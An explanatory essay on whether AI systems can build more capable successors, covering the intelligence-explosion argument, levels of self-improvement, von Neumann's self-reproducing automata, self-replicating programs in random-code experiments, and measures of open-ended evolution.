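# Can AI systems build successors more capable than themselves, and what limits them?

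## What it means for an AI system to build a better successor

An AI system builds a successor when it designs, trains or modifies another AI system, wholly or in part. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, already write code and training data for the models that replace them. The main questions are whether a successor can be more capable than its maker, whether it can then build a more capable successor of its own, and what would stop the process. Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for a process in which each system builds a better one that is also better at building the next.

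Many people initially think that nothing can make something greater than itself. Everyday machines seem to support this, since a stamping press is far more intricate than the spoons it makes. Descartes based an argument for God's existence on a general version of the idea, that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby (1956) discussed the same idea as an objection to thinking machines: a device can select only what its designer made it to select, so it can do no more than the designer can.

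The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) presents the objection as a proof by contradiction in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, but it rewrites its own code and the new version can. The rewriting was a step towards the solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all, which contradicts the assumption. Informally, anything that can produce a more intelligent agent is already as capable as that agent.

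The proof relies on two different senses of "can". A student who cannot read Russian now may be able to learn it. Likewise, a program that cannot solve a problem in one hour on one chip may be able to spend a month producing another program that solves it in an hour. The contradiction disappears once ability is defined as performance with stated time, data and computing power. Yampolskiy himself lists the proof among several suggested obstacles and treats the possibility of a more capable successor as an open problem.

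Ashby answered his critic by comparing a designer to a stoker, who keeps a whole factory running by shovelling coal. Medieval engineers, who knew levers and pulleys, could have argued that no machine will ever amplify a man's power, because no machine gives out more work than the man puts in. The stoker amplifies his power even though energy is conserved at every stage, because his small effort releases the much larger energy in the coal. Ashby thought that a designer could amplify the power to select good answers in the same way. The comparison holds, but the factory stops without coal, and a system likewise needs a source of selection beyond its own to build a successor that exceeds it.

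### The argument for an intelligence explosion

The classic case for a runaway process comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and expected such machines to design all later ones. His argument takes three sentences. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled in the reasoning, and with the tacit steps written out it runs like this:

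1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. People will build a machine that is better than any person at every intellectual activity, and so at designing machines.
3. That machine can design a better machine than people can. Since people designed the first machine, it can design something better than itself.
4. Its product is a better designer again, so step 3 applies to the product too, and to the product's product.
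5. Each machine in the series does what it is able to do.

The conclusion is a series of ever more capable machines, Good's "intelligence explosion".

The first premise is less obvious than it sounds, because "designing machines" covers very different kinds of work. A computer can grade code by running it, but there is no such automatic test for whether a research question deserves a year of effort. The writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) therefore argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that progress on automatically gradable tasks does not show progress on everything else that self-improvement needs. The relevant evidence for premises 1 and 2 is what AI systems do when they take on AI research, both in laboratories and in tests that give them whole projects.

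Step 3 has a gap because Good's machine outdoes any single person, whereas large teams design real AI systems using methods accumulated over decades. A machine could beat the best individual designer and still design worse systems than the team, unless it works much faster or many copies work at once. There might also be little left to improve if people had already come close to the best design that their chips and data allow. This step also relates to von Neumann's work on machines that build machines, in which he conjectured a threshold of complexity, and to theorems about how much a program can add to what it started with.

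The argument depends most on premise 4. Chalmers supports it with the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation. This thesis could fail even if every earlier step of the argument held. Each machine might be somewhat better than its maker, but the difficulty of finding the next improvement might grow faster than the machines improve. Measurements of how research output responds to added effort provide direct evidence on this question. Experiments with evolving computer programs provide less direct evidence, by showing whether repeated improvement continues when nobody steers it.

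The last premise is about circumstances. Chalmers uses "defeater" for anything that keeps a system from using a capacity it has, such as disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He admits that shortages blur the line between lacking a capacity and being unable to use it. If a laboratory runs out of chips, its AI system could be described as having the ability to build a successor but not the opportunity, or as never having had the ability. Either way, evidence on computing power, the time experiments take and the reliability of tests belongs under this premise.

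### What the system changes, and which changes count

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, which has no clear answer. Yampolskiy points out that little of the original code may remain after several rounds, so the system is in effect making a different system that serves the same goals better. Self-improvement also does not require a single program to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the process can involve people, AI agents, automatic evaluators and computing infrastructure together, provided that the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The term "successor" avoids the question of identity but leaves open the more practical question of which part changes.

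The scaffold is the easiest part to change. It is the ordinary code around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and a model can edit it like any other text, though an edit may not help. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu cite a benchmark of written procedures that agents load while they work. Procedures written by humans raised pass rates by 16.2 percentage points, while those written by language models brought no measurable gain. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that a fixed model plausibly has a quality limit that no scaffold it makes can exceed, though the paper assumes this limit rather than deriving it.

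A system can also change the training data. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, keeps the attempts that end in the right answer, and trains on them. Training alters the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour, and some systems change the weights directly rather than through new data. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) mentions one example, GENOME, which applies evolutionary operations to small sets of parameters added to a model. The broadest target is the research process, which involves deciding what to try, how to test it and what to keep. Chen and colleagues describe an automated system that made these decisions through four rounds of training on another model, without human involvement.

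Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, fit all such cases into one formula, which in slightly simplified notation reads

$$X_{k+1} = I_k(X_k; F_k).$$

Here $X_k$ is the $k$-th version of the part being changed, and $F_k is the feedback available at that point. $I_k$ is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes changes, evaluates them and applies the ones it selects. Usually $X$ changes and $I$ stays as the engineers wrote it. The process is recursive only if $I$ gets better too.

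Yampolskiy drew much the same line with three levels:

- **Self-modification** changes a program's code without making the program better at anything. A computer virus that rewrites itself to escape detection is his standard case.
- **Weak self-improvement** raises performance but leaves the basic algorithm in place. Genetic algorithms, which breed and select candidate solutions against a fixed measure of fitness, belong here. The easy gains come early and later ones shrink.
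- **Strong, or recursive, self-improvement** makes the system better at getting better. It could replace the original algorithm with a completely different one, and do so several times.

On this account, a system that engineered a faster kind of memory would reach the strong level, but one that just bought more memory would not, because it would be no better at improving itself afterwards. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example of the strong level, and in July 2026 Zhang and colleagues still put virtually all self-improving language models and agents at the weak level.

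In practice, it is hard to separate general gains in capability from gains in the ability to improve AI systems. A model that gets better at programming in general will also write better training code, so it may become better at improving AI systems even if nobody aimed for that. But it may not, and Liu and colleagues warn that a series of better-performing agents does not by itself establish that the agents are getting better at producing further improvements. A direct test would give the old and new systems the same improvement task and the same resources, then compare their results.

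### One better successor, a long chain, and a chain without limit

Yampolskiy imagines running a compiler, a program that translates and speeds up other programs, on its own code. The first pass might bring a gain of 20% and the second 3%, followed by a few smaller gains until another pass changes nothing. The compiler has built a short chain of better successors without starting an explosion. Evidence that an AI system has produced a better successor therefore shows that such a step is possible, but is almost no evidence that a long chain would follow.

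The third claim is that the chain has no limit, meaning that its systems eventually pass any given level. This is stronger than claiming that the chain never ends. Suppose the first successor scores 10 points above the original system, the second 5 points above the first, the third 2.5 points above the second, and so on forever. Every system is better than its maker, but none reaches 20 points above the original.

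Chalmers gives an example in which speed and intelligence grow without bound. Suppose each machine needs two years of work, at its own speed, to produce a machine that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. By an outside clock, the first generation takes two years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics forbid this, but he thinks human thought is probably not near the physical limits. A chain of successors could therefore be finite and still end far above human ability, so refuting the third claim barely weakens the second. Chen and colleagues likewise warn against treating "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" as the same claim.

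### Capability, complexity, size and speed

All of these claims are about capability, meaning how well a system performs over a stated range of tasks with stated resources. Many comparisons have no answer unless the range is stated. If one program is better at chess and another at poker, as in Yampolskiy's example, neither is more capable overall until someone specifies how much each game matters.

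An object's complexity can grow without its capability growing. Adding a million random digits to a program that never reads them makes its full description much longer, but the program does nothing new. In a passage that Zhang and colleagues quote, von Neumann explains that by "complication" he means "the potentiality to do things", not how involved the object is.

A language model's size usually means the number of its weights. Larger models tend to do better, but Chen and colleagues describe LEVI, a program that uses language models to search for better algorithms. They report that organising the search better let LEVI use a smaller model without losing quality.

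A program that already plays perfect checkers will make the same moves in half the time on a chip twice as fast, so Chalmers does not count a pure gain in speed as a gain in intelligence. But speed does increase capability when time is limited. A chess program with one minute per move looks further ahead on the faster chip. The definition therefore has to state the resources available to the system.

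### Closed loops and external signals

A program that rewrites its own code is a closed loop if its data, its targets and its judgements of success all come from within the machine it runs on. An example is a program on a computer with no network connection, no sensors and no source of random numbers. It has a copy of its own code and can rewrite that code for as long as the power lasts, but what the machine held at the start determines every later version.

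A laboratory where AI systems do the research could gather new data, acquire and design chips, train models and measure what they can do. When an idea is wrong, the experiment fails regardless of what the system expected. An external signal is anything from outside the system that can correct it in this way, such as measurements, proof checkers or the rules of a game.

Random noise does not open the loop, even when it comes from outside. Ashby illustrates this with the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, which contains 13 symbols. If each symbol can be any of 50 signs, 73 binary digits are enough to encode the equation. Ashby calculates that molecular collisions in a cubic centimetre of air produce that code more than a hundred thousand times a second. They produce the code for cos²x + sin²x = 2 just as often. A child who learns mathematics, he remarks, produces fewer equations and becomes more selective.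 Noise can supply candidates for a better successor, but the loop stays closed until something outside helps to tell the good candidates from the bad.

A system can run without human review and still receive information from outside. Chen and colleagues use "closed loop" for any process that runs without human review, so an unattended laboratory would count as closed even if experimental results arrived every minute. Salvaggio compares enclosed recursion to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound breaks down into noise. The comparison fits what could go wrong in a sealed program that receives no outside information. Whether the laboratory avoids this depends on how good its experimental results are and whether the system responds to them.

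### Two ways to measure information

Arguments about what a closed loop can gain use two measures of information, both in bits. A choice between two equally likely options is worth one bit, and each doubling of the options adds another. Ashby imagines a man who hesitates between two plumbers and picks one, which is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits. The man's choice could lead to the larger selection only because the secretary had a directory to look in.

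**Mutual information** is how much learning one thing reduces your uncertainty about another, on average, measured in bits. If one of eight alloys is the strongest and each is equally likely to be it, the uncertainty is 3 bits. A reliable test of whether the strongest alloy is among the first four leaves four candidates, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information between the test result and the answer is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. If the test is wrong one time in ten, the mutual information drops to about 0.53 bits. If someone tosses a coin instead of running the test, it is zero. The same measure applies to a computer's memory. A sealed program that starts with no information about the alloys learns about them only if the mutual information between its memory and the facts about the alloys rises.

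**Kolmogorov complexity** is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs a given object. It applies to a single object and needs no probabilities. For example, the Python program `print("01"*500000)` outputs a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1. The program has 18 characters, or 144 bits at 8 bits per character, so the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity in Python is at most 144 bits. A million coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s, almost never have such a short program. Fewer than one in a thousand of the possible sequences have a program more than ten bits shorter than the sequence itself, so one can usually do little better than write out the whole sequence.

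Algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, does not account for running time or usefulness. A short program may need centuries to print its output, and a record of random coin tosses scores near the top of the scale. One of the obstacles on Yampolskiy's list is the argument that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. Even if this argument is taken at face value, it limits only the length of the successor's shortest description. A successor within that limit could still do far more than its maker in the same time on the same chip.

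## The complexity threshold for machines that build machines

In December 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann lectured on automata at the University of Illinois, and in the fifth lecture he considered whether a machine can only make something simpler than itself. He told his audience that within a minute they could make either answer seem obvious to themselves. If they thought of machine tools, the maker would clearly seem more complicated than the product, because a machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it and rules for how to act while building it. Living things would make the opposite seem clear, because organisms produce others as complicated as themselves and, over many generations, have produced vastly more complicated ones, although no early organism can have held a description of its distant descendants.

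Von Neumann thought that biology could not settle the matter because nobody understood organisms well enough, so he designed a machine on paper. It floats in a container among an unlimited supply of loose parts, which it picks up and joins together. The parts come in about a dozen kinds, including switches, rigid girders, "muscles" that contract, and organs that weld or cut connections. He warned that the choice of parts determines how hard the problem is. If each part could do what a whole organism does, there would be nothing left to explain, and if the parts were single atoms, the designer would get lost in chemical detail. He admitted that starting from ready-made parts left out half of the problem, possibly the more important half.

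### A constructor, a copier, a controller and a tape

The machine works from a tape, which is itself a chain of girders. A joint with a side girder stands for 1, and a joint without one stands for 0. Every machine $X$ that can be assembled from the parts has a description $\phi(X)$ on such a tape, listing the building steps in order.

Three devices use the tape. The constructor, $A$, takes $\phi(X)$, uses it up step by step and builds $X$ from loose parts. The copier, $B$, turns one tape into two identical tapes without carrying out the instructions on it. The controller, $C$, switches $A$ and $B$ on in the right order. Von Neumann had the machine copy tapes rather than finished machines because a machine's parts connect in all directions, which makes it hard to keep track of which ones the copier has already handled. A tape is a chain with a beginning and an end, so the copier can work through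 it in order.

So far the machine-tool principle survives. The constructor builds $X$ only when it receives a description that is as complex as $X$, and two copies of a tape are no more advanced than one. But $X$ can be any machine, so it can be $A+B+C$:

1. The machine $A+B+C$ starts with the tape $\phi(A+B+C)$.
2. The controller switches on the copier, which turns the tape into two.
3. The controller switches on the constructor, which uses up one tape and builds a second $A+B+C$.
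4. The controller ties the remaining tape to the new machine and cuts the pair loose.

The offspring is identical to the original parent, including its tape. The parent now has no tape, but if the copier makes three tapes instead of two, the parent keeps one and can reproduce again.

Von Neumann's machine can reproduce without carrying a description of its own description, which would lead to an infinite regress. Its tape describes $A$, $B$ and $C$ but not the tape itself. The machine uses the tape both as instructions for the constructor and as data for the copier, which makes the offspring's tape. Biologists later learned that living cells use DNA in the same two ways. The definition is also not circular, because von Neumann specified all three devices for an arbitrary $X$ before substituting the machine itself for $X$.

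The tape can also describe another device $D$ that plays no part in reproduction. The machine $A+B+C$ with the tape $\phi(A+B+C+D)$ builds $A+B+C+D$ and gives it a copy of the tape. The product contains everything in its maker plus $D$, so the machine-tool principle is false as a general law.

Random damage can also make a machine's descendants more complex. Changing $A$, $B$ or $C$ usually stops the machine from reproducing properly, and changing their descriptions on the tape usually produces sterile offspring. But a change to the description of $D$ produces an offspring with a modified device $D'$ and a tape that describes $D'$, so all its descendants have $D'$ too. Some versions of $D'$ may be larger than $D$ or able to do more.

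This result is narrower than it looks because the plan for $D$ was already on the tape when $A+B+C$ built $A+B+C+D$, so the parent and its tape together held as much information as the offspring. A line of machines can exceed what its first tape held only if the tape changes, and nothing in $A$, $B$ or $C$ can test whether a change is useful. Random changes, like the noise in Ashby's example, only supply candidates, and for organisms the environment selects among them.

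### How large is the threshold?

Von Neumann concluded that a machine needs a minimum number of parts to build machines as complicated as itself or more so. Machines with fewer parts build only simpler ones, while above the minimum the process can become "explosive". He said he had no good estimate of this minimum, but guessed that it lies "in the millions" for machines made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part. He also had no definition of complication, so he used the number of parts as a crude substitute.

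Von Neumann's argument supports only half of this conclusion. It shows that the threshold, if there is one, is no higher than the size of a machine that reproduces and adds a new device. He did not prove that every machine below some size degenerates, which is also needed to show that a threshold exists.

The number also depends on what counts as a part. In a manuscript of 1952–53, von Neumann replaced the floating parts with a cellular automaton, a grid of squares that all follow the same rule. Each square has 29 possible states and reacts to its four neighbours. In 1995 Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first full implementation, on a similar grid with 32 states. The machine's body takes up 6,329 squares and its tape 145,315, and it needs about 63 billion time steps to copy itself. The body uses far fewer than a million squares, but a grid square is not comparable to a girder,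 so these figures do not refute the earlier guess.

Von Neumann's unfinished manuscript lists five questions about automata. Turing had already answered the one about universal computation. Von Neumann promised positive answers to three others: whether one automaton can build another, whether a single automaton can build every other, and whether an automaton can build a copy of itself. He was more cautious about the fifth, whether automata can progress from simpler to more complicated types and from less to more efficient ones, because "efficiency" first needed a clearer meaning.

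### A program that prints itself

The same trick fits into one line of Python:

`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

This program is a quine, meaning that it prints its own text exactly. The text in quotation marks is the tape. The command `print(c % c)` uses the tape both as a template for the output, with a gap at `%r`, and as the data that fills the gap. The doubled `%%` in the template prints as a single `%`.

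A change to the quoted text shows the difference between the tape and the machine. Suppose a programmer edits the program to read

`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c); print(2+2)'; print(c % c)`

When it runs, it prints a longer program that ends in `print(2+2)`. The longer program prints its own text and then the number 4, which its parent could not do, and every later generation does the same. If the programmer instead adds `print(2+2)` to the end of the original program and leaves the quoted text alone, the program prints 4, but the program it prints lacks the added line.

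The logician Stephen Kleene proved the general result, known as his second recursion theorem, in 1938. Let $f$ be any procedure that takes the text of a program and always returns the text of some program. Then there is a program $e$ that behaves exactly like the program $f(e)$. If $f$ turns a text into a program that prints that text, then $e$ prints its own text.

To prove this, for any program $u$, let $g(u)$ be the program that runs $u$ on $u$'s own text and then runs the program that $u$ outputs. Let $v$ be a program that computes $f(g(u))$ when given $u$, and let $e = g(v)$. When $e$ runs, it first runs $v$ on $v$'s own text, which yields $f(g(v))$. Since $g(v) = e$, this output is $f(e)$, which $e$ then runs.

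Any general-purpose programming language contains programs that can use their own complete text, but a physical system that can run such programs may still be unable to support machines that reproduce. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) showed this with a counterexample in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*. Their cellular automaton is a row of cells on which moving heads compute. Each head marks the cells it leaves, and it stops permanently if it comes close to another head or enters a cell that another head has marked. A single head can carry out any computation, including printing a description of itself. But they prove that no active pattern can multiply without limit, because the heads cannot pass anything on to one another. Turning a description into a machine requires something that can act on the description, so an AI system that writes perfect plans for a successor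 still needs a computer to run them on.

### Copying is not the same as growth

Barry McMullin argues in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* that von Neumann was trying to explain how machines can build machines more complicated than themselves, in a general way and with no fixed ceiling. In his view, many readers mistakenly thought the problem was how a machine can copy itself, and Arthur Burks, who edited von Neumann's lectures for publication in 1966, pursued that question. A solution to the problem McMullin describes would be a large class of constructing machines, from simple to very complicated, in which changes to the tape can lead from any machine to any other. Each machine should also be able to reproduce, because natural selection requires reproduction, although reproduction alone does not guarantee selection.

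Past attempts to define real self-reproduction support McMullin. A crystal makes more of itself as it grows, but few people would say it has solved von Neumann's problem. Von Neumann therefore required that the object also be able to pass on changes. Burks worried about an even more trivial case, a grid on which any square next to a black square turns black, so that blackness "reproduces". In 1970 he proposed to exclude such cases by requiring that the object also be a universal computer.

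In 1973 Gabor Herman showed that this requirement is too weak. He designed a grid whose cells spread in the same trivial way as a crystal but also have the machinery of a universal computer. The grid reproduces and computes with cells simpler than von Neumann's, but its computing plays no part in its reproduction. An AI system can likewise have impressive general abilities and the means to copy itself without being good at building a better system.

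Christopher Langton objected in 1984 that the computing requirement was also too strong, since no known organism reproduces by way of a universal computer. He required instead that the object copy its description and decode it in separate steps, as von Neumann's machine does. His example was a small loop of cells with a string of signals circulating around it. The signals direct an arm that grows out and bends into a new loop, and the same signals pass into the new loop as its description. The loop therefore meets his criterion, but it can build essentially nothing except more loops, so changing its description can produce almost nothing new. McMullin calls the loop trivial, though he questions whether it is clearly so.

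The definition is still unsettled. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, proposes to distinguish the two by altering the object. If it constructs itself, its offspring should inherit changes to its code but not to its machinery, because they rebuild the machinery from the code. These two changes correspond to the two edits to the Python program above. Removing the machinery should also stop the code from spreading. Doubrovinski proves that this test excludes the spreading black squares and that, in an abstract model, observation alone could not replace it. The proof that von Neumann's own machine passes still depends on unproved assumptions.

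None of these criteria measures growth. Even the advantage of a separate tape is less certain than textbook accounts suggest. In *Who Needs Genomes?*, McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp count the specific benefits of reproducing this way among the significant open questions.

### Self-replicating programs from random code

Von Neumann designed his machine by hand, and artificial worlds such as Tierra and Avida also started with a self-copying program that a person had written. If the threshold for self-reproduction were millions of parts, we would not expect a self-copying program to arise by chance.

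In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested what happens without a designed ancestor. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. The language, BFF, has ten instructions, which move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, and loop. All other byte values do nothing. In each round, or epoch, the computer picks random pairs of programs, joins each pair end to end, runs the 128 bytes as one program, and splits the result in half. Programs can overwrite themselves and their partners. The experiment does not score or reward programs.

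The researchers compressed the soup to detect takeovers, since copies of one program compress far better than random bytes. With a small rate of random mutation, self-replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. Turning mutations off made little difference, and the figure rose to about 50% when the sequence of pairings was also fixed.

The replicators were rarely present from the start. In 1,000 runs of only 128 epochs, replicators took over three times. They might have been present in other runs but had too little time to spread, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also planted one handwritten replicator in a random soup. It took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs. They concluded that self-replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

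The same Google team has since revised this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that tests individual programs for self-replication, so they could record when the first replicator appeared and not just when one took over. They counted how many programs each method went through, on average, before it found one:

| Method | Programs tested before the first replicator |
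|---|---|
| Interaction in the BFF soup | 5 million |
| Fresh random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Fresh random programs, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it makes it easier to set the two pointers exactly one program length apart. Interaction is better at finding a first replicator than blind sampling from uniform bytes, but much worse than sampling from a better mixture, which people chose here. Gradual mutation with the best mixture also beat the soup, even when it changed only one byte in 200 per step. Interaction is necessary for a replicator to spread, but it is not an especially good way to find the first one.

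These experiments show that self-replication can require very little code. A BFF replicator fits into 64 bytes, partly because BFF has an instruction that copies a byte and because the experimenters' computer carries out the code. Both are rather powerful parts by von Neumann's standards. In SUBLEQ, a language whose single instruction subtracts and then jumps, the shortest replicator the 2024 team could write by hand takes 60 bytes. When the researchers planted a replicator in a SUBLEQ soup, it often took over, but none arose from random code in billions of executions. None arose in a variant of SUBLEQ with a 25-byte replicator either. The threshold for spontaneous replication therefore varies greatly between languages that can all express the same computations.

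The experiments are much weaker evidence about growth. Self-replication did not by itself set off anything like von Neumann's explosion. The 2024 team did see replicators change and compete after a takeover, but in one setting, where all the code sat on a single long tape, the replicators stayed broadly similar even as they kept changing.

### A proposed threshold for language models

Zhang and colleagues propose that AI has its own version of von Neumann's threshold. They replace self-reproduction with introspection, which they define as a system's ability to simulate its own operation and use the result to choose changes to itself. They conjecture that a system can keep improving itself without outside help only if it starts with this ability. Below the threshold, they expect improvement to stall or reverse.

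The mathematical part concerns ordinary programs. A procedure can simulate a given program for at most $T$ steps, score its behavior, and return a modified program. Kleene's theorem guarantees that some program applies this procedure to its own text. Zhang and colleagues prove two main results about such programs.

The first is that a program of this kind can eventually turn itself into any other program, and every version before the last can still modify itself. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the proof has the program count through all possible strings until it reaches the target, with an evaluator that accepts every change. Reaching a target of 1,000 bits can take more than $10^{300}$ steps. The theorem guarantees that the program can reach a better one if one exists, but the program has no way to recognise it, and Zhang and colleagues prove separately that no procedure can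 always decide whether a change is an improvement.

The second result gives a condition under which a program must contain a description of itself. Suppose a program can make any prescribed edit to any part of itself and leave the rest unchanged. Then it can also make the empty edit, which means writing out its whole text as it stands. If nobody supplies that text from outside, the program must contain a compressed description of itself, which is in effect a tape, and something that expands it.

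The proof requires that the program receive none of its own code from outside and compute every change itself. Real AI systems easily fall outside the first condition, because an agent on an ordinary computer can open the files that hold its scaffold, and a laboratory can give it access to its weights. Zhang and colleagues reply that such a system still depends on external support. That is a fair point about autonomy, but it does not show that the system's successors will stop improving.

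The second condition excludes random mutation, which they place below the threshold and equate with von Neumann's degenerating machines. This seems to be a misreading, because von Neumann's own example of a heritable mutation was a random change to the tape of a machine already above his threshold. Organisms also became more complicated through mutations that none of them computed, which was half of the puzzle he started from.

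#### What they infer about current models

Zhang and colleagues infer from a survey of experiments and from how language models work that today's models are below the threshold, though they acknowledge that this is not a proof. The experimental results conflict. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour, which suggests that the first model has some private access to its own workings. Song and colleagues compared 21 models and found no such advantage. Zhang and colleagues sum up the evidence as "quasi-introspection", meaning partial and unreliable self-knowledge. They add that a model's weights take up far more space than the text it can read at once, and that an agent that rewrites its scaffold but not its model changes only part of itself.

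Zhang and colleagues also note that many self-improvement loops stall after a few rounds, as one would expect if the conjecture were true. These plateaus are weak evidence for an introspection threshold, because a loop with a poor evaluator would also stall, whether or not the system understood itself. They also treat the damage from training on a model's own output as a separate cause, which would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself.

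#### Does a builder need to understand itself?

A simpler objection to the conjecture is that building something better requires knowledge of the thing being built, but not necessarily of the builder. The engineers who train language models have no description of their own brains, and they cannot say what most of the weights in their models do. They choose a training procedure, run it, and test the result. An AI system could do the same, and its successor could have a completely different design, in which case a perfect self-description might be of little use. Von Neumann's copier is an extreme case of building without understanding, since it duplicates a tape it cannot interpret.

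Zhang and colleagues argue that a system that cannot predict what its changes will do can make only shallow ones. Self-knowledge probably does help, for example by letting a system aim new training data at the mistakes it tends to make. But when a system cannot predict the effect of a change, it can often try the change and measure the effect. Zhang and colleagues accept that an external judge can replace foresight, and object only that the system then depends on the judge. The theorem also requires that a system be able to make every change everywhere, but a system can improve with much less, such as the ability to make one useful change in a thousand places.

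To make the conjectured threshold measurable, researchers would need a way to score a system's self-knowledge and the score at which its successors should start to improve. Zhang and colleagues say they have no single measure of this kind, and leave open whether the change would be sudden or gradual. Von Neumann's count of parts does not help, because two models with the same number of weights can differ enormously in what they can do. His construction proves that a machine can build a more complicated one, but no one has yet defined a threshold that could be measured in an AI system.

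## Open-ended evolution and how it is measured

Von Neumann's construction shows that a machine can build a more complicated one, but not that its descendants will keep doing so. In artificial life, the field that studies evolving systems in software, open-ended evolution means evolution that keeps producing new adaptive forms with no evident upper limit. This is hard to judge by eye, because the self-copying programs that kept changing but stayed broadly similar could look endlessly novel to one observer and stagnant to another.

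The number of new forms is a poor measure of open-ended evolution, because a program that prints random strings produces new ones forever. A long period with little change does not prove that evolution has stopped, since the fossil record contains many such periods between bursts of innovation. To judge whether a system has stopped evolving, researchers have to decide what to count, which new things matter and how long to wait.

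### Counting the innovations that last

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, treat an innovation as important if it persists. They track "components", which can be genes, whole genotypes or families of species, and give each one a counter. The counter $a_i(t)$, called the component's activity, is the number of time steps for which component $i$ has existed by time $t$. It drops to zero if the component dies out. Diversity is the number of components that exist at time $t$:

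$$D(t) = \#\{i : a_i(t) > 0\}$$

Mean cumulative activity is their average activity:

$$\bar{A}(t) = \frac{1}{D(t)} \sum_i a_i(t)$$

New activity includes only components whose activity lies between two limits, $a_0$ and $a_1$:

$$A_{new}(t) = \frac{1}{D(t)} \sum_{i:\, a_0 \le a_i(t) \le a_1} a_i(t)$$

The lower limit excludes components that may have survived by luck, and the upper limit excludes those that are no longer new. Here is an example with three components, P, Q and R, and with both limits set to 3:

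| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of P | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Activity of Q | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Activity of R | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Diversity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean cumulative activity | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| New activity | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

At step 3, the activities add up to 6, so the mean is 6/3 = 2. Only P has reached 3, so new activity is 3/3 = 1. At step 4, P is too old to count as new and R is still too young. Q dies out before it reaches the limit, so it never contributes to new activity.

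Some components last a long time by chance. To remove this effect, the researchers pair each run of an artificial system with a "neutral shadow". Whenever a creature is born in the real run, a randomly chosen shadow creature reproduces, and whenever one dies in the real run, a randomly chosen shadow creature dies. The mutation rate is also the same, so the shadow lacks only selection.

The shadow shows which activity levels are common without selection. The researchers find the level that is equally likely to come from either run and place $a_0$ and $a_1$ just below and above it. They then subtract the shadow's new and mean activity from those of the real run, and sort systems into three classes by what remains:

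| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero |
| 2. Bounded adaptive activity | bounded | positive | bounded |
| 3. Unbounded adaptive activity | unbounded | positive | bounded |

"Positive" means that the long-run average stays above zero. "Unbounded" means that the highest value so far grows at least in proportion to time. The second standard is strict, because a quantity that grows like the logarithm of time counts as bounded even though it eventually passes any fixed level.

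### Echo and the fossil record

Bedau, Snyder and Packard applied these statistics to Echo, a model that John Holland built to show how natural selection creates complex structures. Echo's agents carry strings of letters that determine which other agents they fight, trade with and mate with. They gather resources, lose some to a "metabolic tax", and reproduce when they have enough to copy their strings. An agent's success depends on its surroundings and on the other agents, not on a scoring formula.

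The researchers varied the mutation rate, the tax and the probability of interaction, and ran a shadow alongside each run. When mutation was very rare, usually only one genotype existed at a time. When almost every child was a mutant, useful genotypes could not spread. Runs at both extremes fell into class 1. With moderate mutation, frequent interaction and a substantial tax, new and mean activity rose well above the shadow's, but diversity levelled off, which put these runs in class 2. No run reached class 3.

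Bedau and colleagues compared Echo with two sets of fossil data, one with 7,111 families from all kingdoms and one with 3,358 families of marine animals. Over more than 500 million years, diversity fell during mass extinctions but rose overall, new families kept appearing, and mean activity stayed bounded, which puts the fossil record in class 3. Bedau and colleagues concluded that Echo lacks whatever causes the unbounded growth in the biosphere, and they suspected the same of every artificial system then in existence. Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997), in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, had already found a similar contrast between the fossil record and two simpler models.

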